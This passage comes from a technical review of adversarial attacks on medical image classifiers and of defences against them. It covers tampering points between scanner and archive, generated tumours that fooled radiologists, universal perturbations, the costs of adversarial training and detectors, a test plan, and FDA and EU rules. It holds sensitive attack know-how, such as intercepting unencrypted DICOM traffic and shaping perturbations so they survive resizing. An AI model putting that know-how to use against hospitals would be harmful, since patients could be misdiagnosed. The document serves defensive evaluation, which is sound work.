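Anyone who can alter medical records usually has simpler ways to cheat than adding adversarial noise. An intruder could swap in another patient's scan or rewrite the report, and a clinic could enter a false code. Finlayson and Kohane reply that swapped images are easier to catch than adversarial ones. Retina photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with all previous submissions. Adversarial noise leaves those identifying features in place. In borderline cases, where specialists often disagree, a human reviewer would also struggle to show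 that the classifier's answer was wrong.

This reply applies best to the clinic and the drug company, because someone else runs the classifier and the image may be the only thing they control. It applies less well to an intruder inside the hospital, who may be able to change the classifier's output directly. It also assumes that insurers check for reused images. Finlayson and Kohane propose such checks but do not report anyone using them.

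No source cited here documents an adversarial image being used against a working clinical classifier outside an experiment. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, since the image would look normal. *DICOMHawk* (2026) describes a decoy medical imaging system that ran for 424 days and recorded six attackers on its image-transfer service and nine on its archive service. Those attackers may have wanted patient data or a ransom, so the figures are weak evidence of image tampering.

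### From the scanner to the reader

A scanner's workstation saves each image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, and sends it to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). This central archive stores the images and delivers them to other computers. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a figure of more than 90% for the share of healthcare institutions that use a PACS, and adds that many of these systems lack modern security features. The classifier typically receives a copy from the archive and shrinks it to the size its network needs, while the radiologist opens the original on a viewing workstation.

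| Step | What an intruder could change | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens or scanner | The scene, for example with a patch | Equipment checks and test images |
| Scanner and its workstation | Every image before it leaves | Software updates, logins, locked rooms |
| Network | Images in transit | Encryption with valid certificates |
| Archive | Stored images and records | Digital signatures, logins, limited internet exposure |
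| Classifier's server | The resized image, or the result itself | Restricted access |
| Reader's workstation | The image on the screen | Signature checks in the viewer, antivirus software |

A digital signature is the most general of these controls. The scanner computes a short code from the pixels and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the signature check fails, whatever the classifier's architecture. A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing, and lossy compression invalidates it, so a trusted system must sign the compressed file again. Mirsky and colleagues call signatures the best way to detect tampering. Some PACS suppliers offered them, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use them.

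An attacker could in principle alter an image before the scanner digitally signs it. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Byra and colleagues on the step that turns radio-frequency signals into an ultrasound image, which reduced a fatty-liver classifier's accuracy by 48%. If the scanner signed the image after this step, it would certify the altered version.

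Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital, with its permission. They took 30 seconds to hide a small device between a CT scanner and the network, and then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, and the device could read it both times because it was not encrypted, even though one of the connections was supposed to be. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

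That was one hospital and one supplier in 2019, so it does not show how common the problem is now. The threat model in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) still includes outsiders who reach DICOM services over the internet. They could copy images, insert false records, delete and replace existing ones, or shut the service down.

### Tumours that radiologists see too

An intruder with access to CT scans can do more than add faint noise. Mirsky and colleagues trained image generators to add lung nodules to healthy scans and remove them from cancerous ones. They gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience, who did not know that 60 had been altered.

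The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the generator had removed nodules. On the 20 untouched scans, they made one error in 60 readings. The paper's per-patient results give a 90% success rate for removal, but its text gives 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. The paper also describes a prize-winning lung-screening network as completely fooled, but in the same per-patient results the network still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules the generator had removed.

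Warning the radiologists helped only a little. In a second trial of 20 scans, they were told about the attack but still misdiagnosed 60% to 70% of the scans with added cancers and about 90% of those with cancers removed. These rates are rough because the trial had only five scans of each kind.

Cruder edits were much easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted copies of real nodules into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake but also flagged three of ten genuine scans.

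Scans edited to show a false tumour change a human reader's answer as well as the classifier's, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A robust architecture or adversarial training would not help, because even a perfectly robust network should report the tumour in the picture. Hospitals have to protect against this attack by securing the files.

### Radiologists as a check on altered images

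*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested the same kind of edit on mammograms. The classifier, a modified VGG11, had an AUROC of 0.82 on 438 real test images. Inserting or removing cancerous tissue changed its output on 251 of the 363 images it had classified correctly (69.1%), including 42 of 44 cancers.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether mammograms were real or fake, with equal numbers of each. Between two rounds of this test, they studied 100 real images next to their altered versions.

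| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted, before training | Fakes spotted, after training | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2's detection rate for fakes rose by 14 points, but her recognition rate for real images fell by 16 points, so she may simply have become more suspicious. The least experienced reader got worse at finding fakes.

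Fakes would be far rarer in a clinic than in this study, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one image in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist who performed like Reader 4 after training would have a 70% chance of catching it, but would also flag about 500 real images per 10,000. However, the readers saw only reduced-resolution images without patient histories, and might have done better with full-resolution images and histories.

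Zhou and colleagues argue that faint noise may be easier for a hospital to catch than edited anatomy. If noise makes the classifier report cancer, the mammogram still looks healthy, and a radiologist may notice the mismatch. This requires someone to read the image independently, but according to Finlayson and Kohane, in April 2018 the US regulator approved the first diagnostic image software that works without a clinician's input. A mismatch is also weaker evidence of an attack in borderline cases, where a doctor and a classifier may disagree anyway. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mirsky and colleagues tested whether a wrong answer from the software changes the radiologist's own diagnosis.

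### One pattern for every scan

FGSM and PGD normally compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image first. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the network's answer on most images. An intruder could prepare it in advance and add it to every scan passing through a compromised computer.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, made such patterns for seven CNNs they had fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order, adding FGSM steps while keeping the pattern within a size limit. In their L∞ tests, the limit was about 9.5/255 for skin lesions, 10/255 for chest X-rays and 15/255 for OCT, a cross-sectional scan of the retina. These limits are roughly two to four times the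 4/255 common on ImageNet, though Hirano and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible.

The table gives the share of test images whose predicted class changed, for five of the networks.

| Network | Skin lesions (7 classes) | OCT (4 classes) | Chest X-ray (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| VGG16 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 50.0% |
| VGG19 | 87.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
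| ResNet50 | 87.9% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.9% | 73.0% | 71.7% |

Random patterns of the same size changed at most about 15% of predictions. The attack made both VGGs label most chest X-rays normal, so they missed most cases of pneumonia. This changed only about half of the predictions, because half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia. Similarly, giving every OCT image the same label would change about 75% of predictions, because the four classes were equally common. The chest X-ray results therefore do not support Hirano and colleagues' view that the two VGGs are relatively robust, which they suggest is because these networks are shallower.

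VGG16 was more resistant than ResNet50 to some targeted patterns, which push every image towards one chosen class. With a small L2 pattern aimed at melanoma, VGG16 labelled 40.4% of skin images as melanoma, and ResNet50 labelled 92.4%. But when the target was a normal chest X-ray, the rates were 95.6% for VGG16 and 95.7% for ResNet50.

An attacker with a universal pattern doesn't need the individual scan, but building the pattern still requires the network or a close substitute. L2 patterns built on Inception V3 changed about 45% of the other networks' predictions on skin lesions, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on OCT. The attacker also needs images to build the pattern from. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* examines whether ordinary photographs can be used instead of medical ones.

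Adversarial retraining protected some types of medical image much more than others. Hirano and colleagues retrained Inception V3 five times and built a new pattern against it after each round, which avoids the error of testing a retrained network on old adversarial images. The share of predictions that the pattern changed fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on OCT, but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin lesions. On chest X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, largely because the network now labelled most attacked images normal.

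Hirano and colleagues argue that universal patterns are hard to detect because they are so faint. That may be true of a single image, but a pattern is easier to detect when it is reused across many. Averaging thousands of scans blurs the differences between patients and leaves the shared pattern in place, so a comparison with the average of older scans might expose it, though Hirano and colleagues did not test this.

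### Laboratory attacks under hospital conditions

In most of the medical attacks in earlier sections, the attacker had the network's weights and changed the resized image within a per-pixel limit, and no human reader was involved. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that it mainly simulated white-box attacks and that its defences may need testing again under more realistic conditions. An intruder would usually need access to the classifier's own server to get both the weights and the resized image, and with that access it would be easier to change the classifier's result directly than to alter the image.

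The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Finlayson and Kohane used the weights of three ResNet-50 classifiers to run PGD at ε = 0.02 and reduced all of them to 0% accuracy. They then built the attack on a separately trained ResNet-50, to represent an attacker who still knew the architecture but not the weights. Accuracy was 0.01% on retina photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions.

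A commercial product may be a hybrid system rather than a single network. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes a study by Shah and colleagues in which attacks built on one CNN lowered accuracy by 45% for CNN-based diagnosis, but by only 0.6% for a hybrid system that looks for individual lesions. The attacks were not designed for the hybrid system, so the result shows only that it resisted attacks transferred from another model.

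Rounding removes only the smallest perturbations, such as those at the three main budgets in the kidney-slide study. An attacker limited to 8-bit files would have to change a pixel by at least 1/255. At that budget, the undefended CNNs and vision transformers that Benz and colleagues tested on ImageNet all failed almost completely, so the transformer's advantage at smaller budgets would be of little use. But many radiology files have finer steps. Zhou and colleagues' original mammograms had 16 bits per pixel, so a change of 4/255 spans 1,028 steps and rounding hardly affects it.

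Compression helps mainly against an attacker who does not account for it, as the Imagenette tests of JPEG showed. Those tests used photographs, and Mirsky and colleagues note that hospitals usually do not compress medical scans.

Resizing can also weaken an attack that does not account for it. Suppose software shrinks an image from 3,136 to 224 pixels a side by averaging blocks of 14×14 pixels. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every pixel's value by 4/255, the 196 changes in each block mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.29/255. An attacker who knows about the resizing can shift all the values in a block in the same direction, so the full 4/255 reaches the network. In the earlier filter tests on photographs, shrinking and re-enlarging the images undid few of the attacks on ResNet50.

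Query limits are a more practical obstacle. Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on one image. A clinic that can submit 20 images a day to an insurer would need 250 days to make that many queries, and the insurer could notice thousands of near-identical submissions. The kidney-slide study included Square Attack but did not vary the number of queries. A query limit does not prevent a transferred attack or the use of a universal pattern prepared in advance.

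Attacks made physically, as the image is captured, are the least tested. Finlayson and Kohane suggest that an ophthalmologist could fix an adversarial patch to the camera lens so that every photograph appears to show disease. A code computed at capture would not reveal the patch, because it is already in the picture. Their experiment used patches pasted into the images digitally. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on all three tasks, and to between 1.4% and 9.7% when they built the patch on a separately trained network. Ordinary image patches of the same size left accuracy at 67.5% to 92.1%, so covering part of the picture does not explain the effect. A real patch on a lens would be out of focus, and the lighting would change its colours. Al Nasim and colleagues cite a non-medical experiment in which many FGSM images remained adversarial despite changes in viewpoint and lighting, but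 that does not show that a lens patch would work.

### What has been compared across CNNs, VGG and vision transformers

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski wrote in 2023 that nobody had presented attacks on vision transformers for medical images, although the kidney-slide and SEViT studies had done so in 2022. In 2025, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* still called such studies relatively few. The table covers the medical experiments discussed so far.

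| Condition | Networks tested on medical images | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| White-box noise on the resized image | ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT in the skin-disease study | A stated budget and confirmed new attacks after retraining |
| Attacks transferred between networks | Four CNNs, including VGG-16, and three transformers (Curl and colleagues) | Transfer from CNNs to transformers and back |
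| Queries without gradients | ResNet, BiT and ViT on kidney slides | VGG, and different query limits |
| Universal perturbations | Seven CNNs, including VGG16 and VGG19 (Hirano and colleagues) | Vision transformers |
| Digital patches | ResNet-50 (Finlayson and Kohane) | VGG and vision transformers |
| Edited anatomy, with human readers | A lung-screening network (Mirsky and colleagues) and a modified VGG11 (Zhou and colleagues) | A comparison of architectures on the same images |
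| Changes to the original file before resizing | None | All three types |
| Patches captured by a real camera | None | All three types |

Only the studies in the first two rows include a ResNet, a VGG and a vision transformer, and both have serious faults. The most relevant test of tampering with the archive would start from the stored file and apply the hospital's own resizing before the image reaches each network. It would also show whether the small perturbation budgets at which vision transformers did better on kidney slides matter in practice.

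## Choosing and testing a defence for a clinical classifier

The published evidence is good enough to draw up a shortlist of networks and defences, but no comparison shows which pair will work best on a particular kind of scan. Adversarial training belongs on the shortlist because it has held up against attacks designed to defeat it. The networks could include a vision transformer, whatever network the product already uses, and a ConvNeXt, which did well with adversarial training on both photographs and skin lesions. The developer then has to weigh each defence's gain in accuracy under attack against its loss on ordinary images, which are nearly all the images a hospital handles.

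### When adversarial training pays on the kidney slides

Suppose a share p of images is attacked. If a defence lowers performance on clean images by c and raises it on attacked images by g, it pays when p · g is greater than (1 − p) · c, which means

p > c / (c + g)

The kidney-cancer results of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give c and g for two networks. Adversarial training lowered AUROC on clean images by 0.006 for ResNet and 0.020 for ViT. We calculated the break-even shares in the table from the study's averages.

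| Attack budget (ε) | Gain for ResNet | ResNet breaks even at | Gain for ViT | ViT breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.032 | 16% | −0.012 | Never |
| 0.00075 | 0.195 | 3.0% | 0.014 | 59% |
| 0.0015 | 0.503 | 1.2% | 0.079 | 20% |

At the largest of these budgets, adversarial training gives a net benefit for ResNet once about one image in 80 is attacked, and for ViT once about one in five is. At the smallest budget, it gives no net benefit for ViT at any attack rate, because it lowered AUROC on both clean and attacked images.

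The same method can compare all four combinations of network and training. At ε = 0.0015, the undefended ResNet has the highest average when fewer than 0.5% of images are attacked, the undefended ViT when between 0.5% and about 3.7% are, and the adversarially trained ResNet above that. The adversarially trained ViT is never best, because the adversarially trained ResNet had a higher AUROC both with and without an attack. A developer who first picked the ViT as the more robust undefended network and then added adversarial training would therefore have ended up with a worse classifier than the adversarially trained ResNet.

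These thresholds are imprecise. ResNet's clean AUROC varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is more than the 0.006 it lost with the defence. If the defended ResNet varied about as much, the true break-even share at the largest budget could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. For ViT, given the variation between runs, it could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

Adversarial training also lowered clean AUROC more on the stomach-cancer slides, from 0.782 to 0.754 for ResNet and from 0.768 to 0.737 for ViT. ResNet's break-even share at the largest budget was 4.5%, nearly four times the kidney figure, even though the defence helped more under attack on the stomach slides.

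### Why the break-even share is only a rough guide

AUROCs cannot strictly be averaged, because they are computed over pairs of images from different classes, and some pairs mix an attacked image with a clean one. If the share of attacked images, p, is the same in both classes, mixed pairs make up 2p(1 − p) of the total. When p is 1.2%, that is 2.4% of pairs, while pairs of two attacked images make up only 0.014%. The published figures cover all-clean and all-attacked pairs, but not mixed ones. The simple average is correct only if the AUROC for mixed pairs is midway between the other two.

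A bigger problem is that attackers choose which images to alter, so attacks are not random. A dishonest clinic might alter only the borderline cases that bring in money, and fewer than 1% of images could then account for most of the harm. The attacker can also respond to the defence by using a larger budget or a different method, so both p and g depend on what the developer does.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than to estimate p. According to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling.

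A developer who cannot estimate p can compare the worst losses. For ResNet, the loss is 0.006 from training unnecessarily and up to 0.503 from failing to train, at the budgets tested. For ViT, the figures are 0.020 and 0.079. This comparison favours training both networks, but it ignores how rare attacks may be. A small loss on every clean image can harm more patients than a large loss on a few attacked ones.

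### What a lower AUROC means for patients

A clinic uses a classifier at a fixed threshold, where its sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines the trade-off between the two:

sensitivity = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(specificity) )

In a two-class test with the same AUROCs as the kidney classifiers and a specificity of 90%, the fall from 0.960 to 0.954 for ResNet would lower sensitivity from 88.4% to 86.5%, so the classifier would miss 19 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. The fall from 0.958 to 0.938 for ViT would lower sensitivity from 87.7% to 81.4%, or 63 more missed patients per 1,000. These figures assume idealised score distributions, which real scores rarely follow, but they show that a loss of 0.02 in AUROC can matter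 clinically.

The defence can also shift the scores without changing AUROC, which depends only on their order. If adversarial training halved every logit, a patient with a predicted disease probability of 90% would get 75% instead, and a classifier with a threshold of 80% would miss that patient. The new probabilities would also be too low if the original ones were accurate, because about 90% of the patients with a score of 75% would have the disease. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the scores and reset the threshold after adding a defence, using clean images held out from training.

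Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. A one-point fall in overall accuracy could come from a ten-point fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, with no change for anyone else. The effect can differ between diseases, as it did in the chest X-ray study by Han and colleagues.

### What adversarial training cost in smaller networks

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy can vary widely between networks. In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo adversarially trained three convolutional networks on small medical images, using FGSM at ε = 0.001. The table shows the change in each network's clean accuracy, in percentage points.

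| Images | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | −5.1 | −7.1 | Not tested |
| Chest X-ray | −1.8 | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| Skin lesions | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Retinal OCT scans | −2.5 | −7.5 | Not trained |

MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three, lost the most on every dataset. The break-even formula works better here than with AUROC because accuracies can be averaged. On chest X-rays under FGSM at ε = 0.005, the break-even share is 15% for DenseNet121, 31% for ResNet50 and 39% for MobileNetV2. These shares are much higher than ResNet's on the kidney slides, partly because FGSM is a weak attack and did less damage to the undefended networks. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the results may not carry over to full-size scans.

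MobileNetV2's result on breast ultrasound shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a defence. After adversarial training, the network was 71.8% accurate on clean images and 73.1% to 75.0% accurate on attacked ones. About 73% of the training scans showed no cancer, so a network that labelled every scan as cancer-free would reach a similar accuracy with a sensitivity of zero. Yenumala and colleagues do not report sensitivity, so readers cannot rule out that MobileNetV2 did this.

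The computer used for the experiments had 16 GB of memory and basic graphics, and was not powerful enough to adversarially train ResNet50 on the OCT collection of about 109,000 scans. A small hospital team could face the same limit, and might then choose a less suitable network because it needs less computing power to train.

### A tuberculosis classifier and its detector

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, a preprint from May 2026, compares adversarial training with detection. It covers three CNNs and three transformers that sort chest X-rays into healthy, tuberculosis and COVID-19. All six were at least 93% accurate on clean images. The white-box attacks used ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, and the iterative ones took 20 steps.

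The preprint tested adversarial training only on ResNet50, where it lowered accuracy under white-box attack. The undefended network was 47% to 54% accurate, compared with 39% to 41% after PGD training and 39% to 42% after TRADES. The preprint does not report the clean accuracy of either trained network, so any loss of accuracy on ordinary X-rays is unknown.

This looks more like a failed experiment than evidence against adversarial training. The attacks gave inconsistent results. On the more balanced of two datasets, the undefended ResNet50 kept 0.5% accuracy under FGSM, 21.0% under PGD and 53.5% under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack as PGD. FGSM's single step should not do more damage than 20 smaller ones. The adversarial training may also have failed. The researchers froze all but the last three layers during ordinary fine-tuning, and if they did the same in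 adversarial training, the network could not change most of the features that the attack exploits.

The detector did far better on paper. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's features z on clean training images, then measures how unusual a new image is:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance adjusts for features that naturally vary a lot or vary together. If D is above a threshold, the system does not classify the image. With this detector, ResNet50 was 96.9% accurate under all four attacks, in both the white-box and black-box tests.

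That figure counts only the images that the detector let through, which is why it hardly differs from the network's 96.7% accuracy on clean images. The preprint does not give the share of images rejected. Suppose two detectors each screen 1,000 clean X-rays, and one rejects 20 while the other rejects 400. Accuracy on the rest could be 96.9% for both, but the second leaves 400 for a person to read. Tuberculosis screening software is most useful where radiologists are scarce, so a high rejection rate could defeat its purpose.

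The detector also worked less well on some networks. Under the basic iterative method, accuracy on the accepted images was 76.0% for MobileNet and 81.1% for ViT, so the detector was probably accepting attacked images. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, combine a small CNN with a random forest that uses image statistics, such as how irregular the frequencies are. The resulting detector sorts X-rays into clean and attacked but makes no diagnosis. The paper reports 108 false alarms and 244 missed attacked images but does not give the size of the test set, so readers cannot calculate the error rates.

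The detector's AUROC was 0.919 for PGD at ε = 0.006. If its scores followed the same bell curves as in the sensitivity example, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean X-rays would catch about 36% of attacks. A department that takes 200 X-rays a day would have about two false alarms daily.

Chahid and colleagues measured a processing time of 2.74 milliseconds per image for their combined detector and classifier, which would not slow a clinic down. The CNN alone took 13.04 milliseconds, but they explain that the combined system uses a lighter CNN, so the two times do not show how much time the detector adds to a given classifier. They too left testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work.

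### A test plan

The kidney-slide study comes closest to a usable model, with five training runs, patients from an outside hospital and several attacks. A developer could extend its design as follows:

- Match the networks in size and pre-training, and give each the same number of attempts at finding good training settings. VGG-16 is much larger than ResNet-50 or ViT-S, but replacing its fully connected layers with averaging and one small layer leaves about 15 million parameters.
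- Try every defence on every network it can run on, and include each network without a defence.
- Run AutoAttack afresh on every trained network, with a substitute for the loss that needs three classes if there are only two. If the product includes a filter, detector or vote, add an adaptive attack on the whole system. For the tuberculosis classifier, that would include the steps that crop each X-ray to the lungs and adjust its contrast.
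- Plot accuracy against budget, from about 0.0005 to 4/255, and continue until the attack succeeds on every image. If it never does, the attack is faulty.
- Add black-box tests, with surrogates from both families, some of them adversarially trained, and a query attack with a realistic limit.
- Repeat each training run at least five times and report the spread.
- Measure the final results on patients from hospitals that supplied no training images. Report sensitivity, specificity and calibration on clean images for each patient group, along with the share of images rejected and the time per image.

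AutoAttack takes considerable computing time. In tests by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, it took 5.3 seconds per tile on ResNet and 6.7 on ViT. Training three networks under four defence settings, with five runs of each combination, produces 60 classifiers. If each attack takes six seconds, testing every classifier on 1,000 images at six budgets would take 25 days on one graphics card. The developer can save time by starting with the smallest budget and not retesting a classifier on an image once an attack succeeds, since the same altered image is also allowed at every larger budget.

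Choosing a defence by architecture would be justified if the best defence differed between the networks, for example if adversarial training worked better than purification on ResNet but worse on ViT under adaptive attacks. A larger gain for one network is not enough to justify it. On the kidney slides, the gain from adversarial training was 0.424 larger for ResNet than for ViT at ε = 0.0015, but adversarial training was the best option tested for both networks under that attack.

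The reversal would also have to be larger than the variation between runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, then with five runs per combination, chance alone could make the benefit of a defence appear to differ by almost four points between two networks. The reversal should also appear at neighbouring budgets and on the outside patients. This evidence would be enough to choose between the developer's own candidates, but a general rule for transformers or CNNs would need the same result on other networks of each type.

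### What regulators require

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers devices that contain software, including AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the February 2026 version made only minor changes to align the guidance with new quality management rules. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit evidence of the devices' cybersecurity.

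The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit. Such an attacker could insert an adversarial X-ray between the scanner and the classifier. In the same guidance, the FDA asks how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. A universal perturbation added to every scan could be one such attack.

The guidance recommends tests with malformed or unexpected inputs, fuzz testing (feeding software large amounts of random or faulty data) and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. It also recommends that manufacturers report how independent the testers were and repeat the tests regularly after release, for example once a year. The list does not mention adversarial examples or set a minimum robust accuracy. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find adversarial examples, because an adversarial X-ray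 is a valid file and random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones rarely fool a classifier. A manufacturer could still include AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, since the guidance calls for evidence that the device's protections work against the threats the manufacturer has identified.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and tampering with training data or pre-trained components among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. But it doesn't set a test attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify all three.

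Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, but Article 15 does not yet apply to it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
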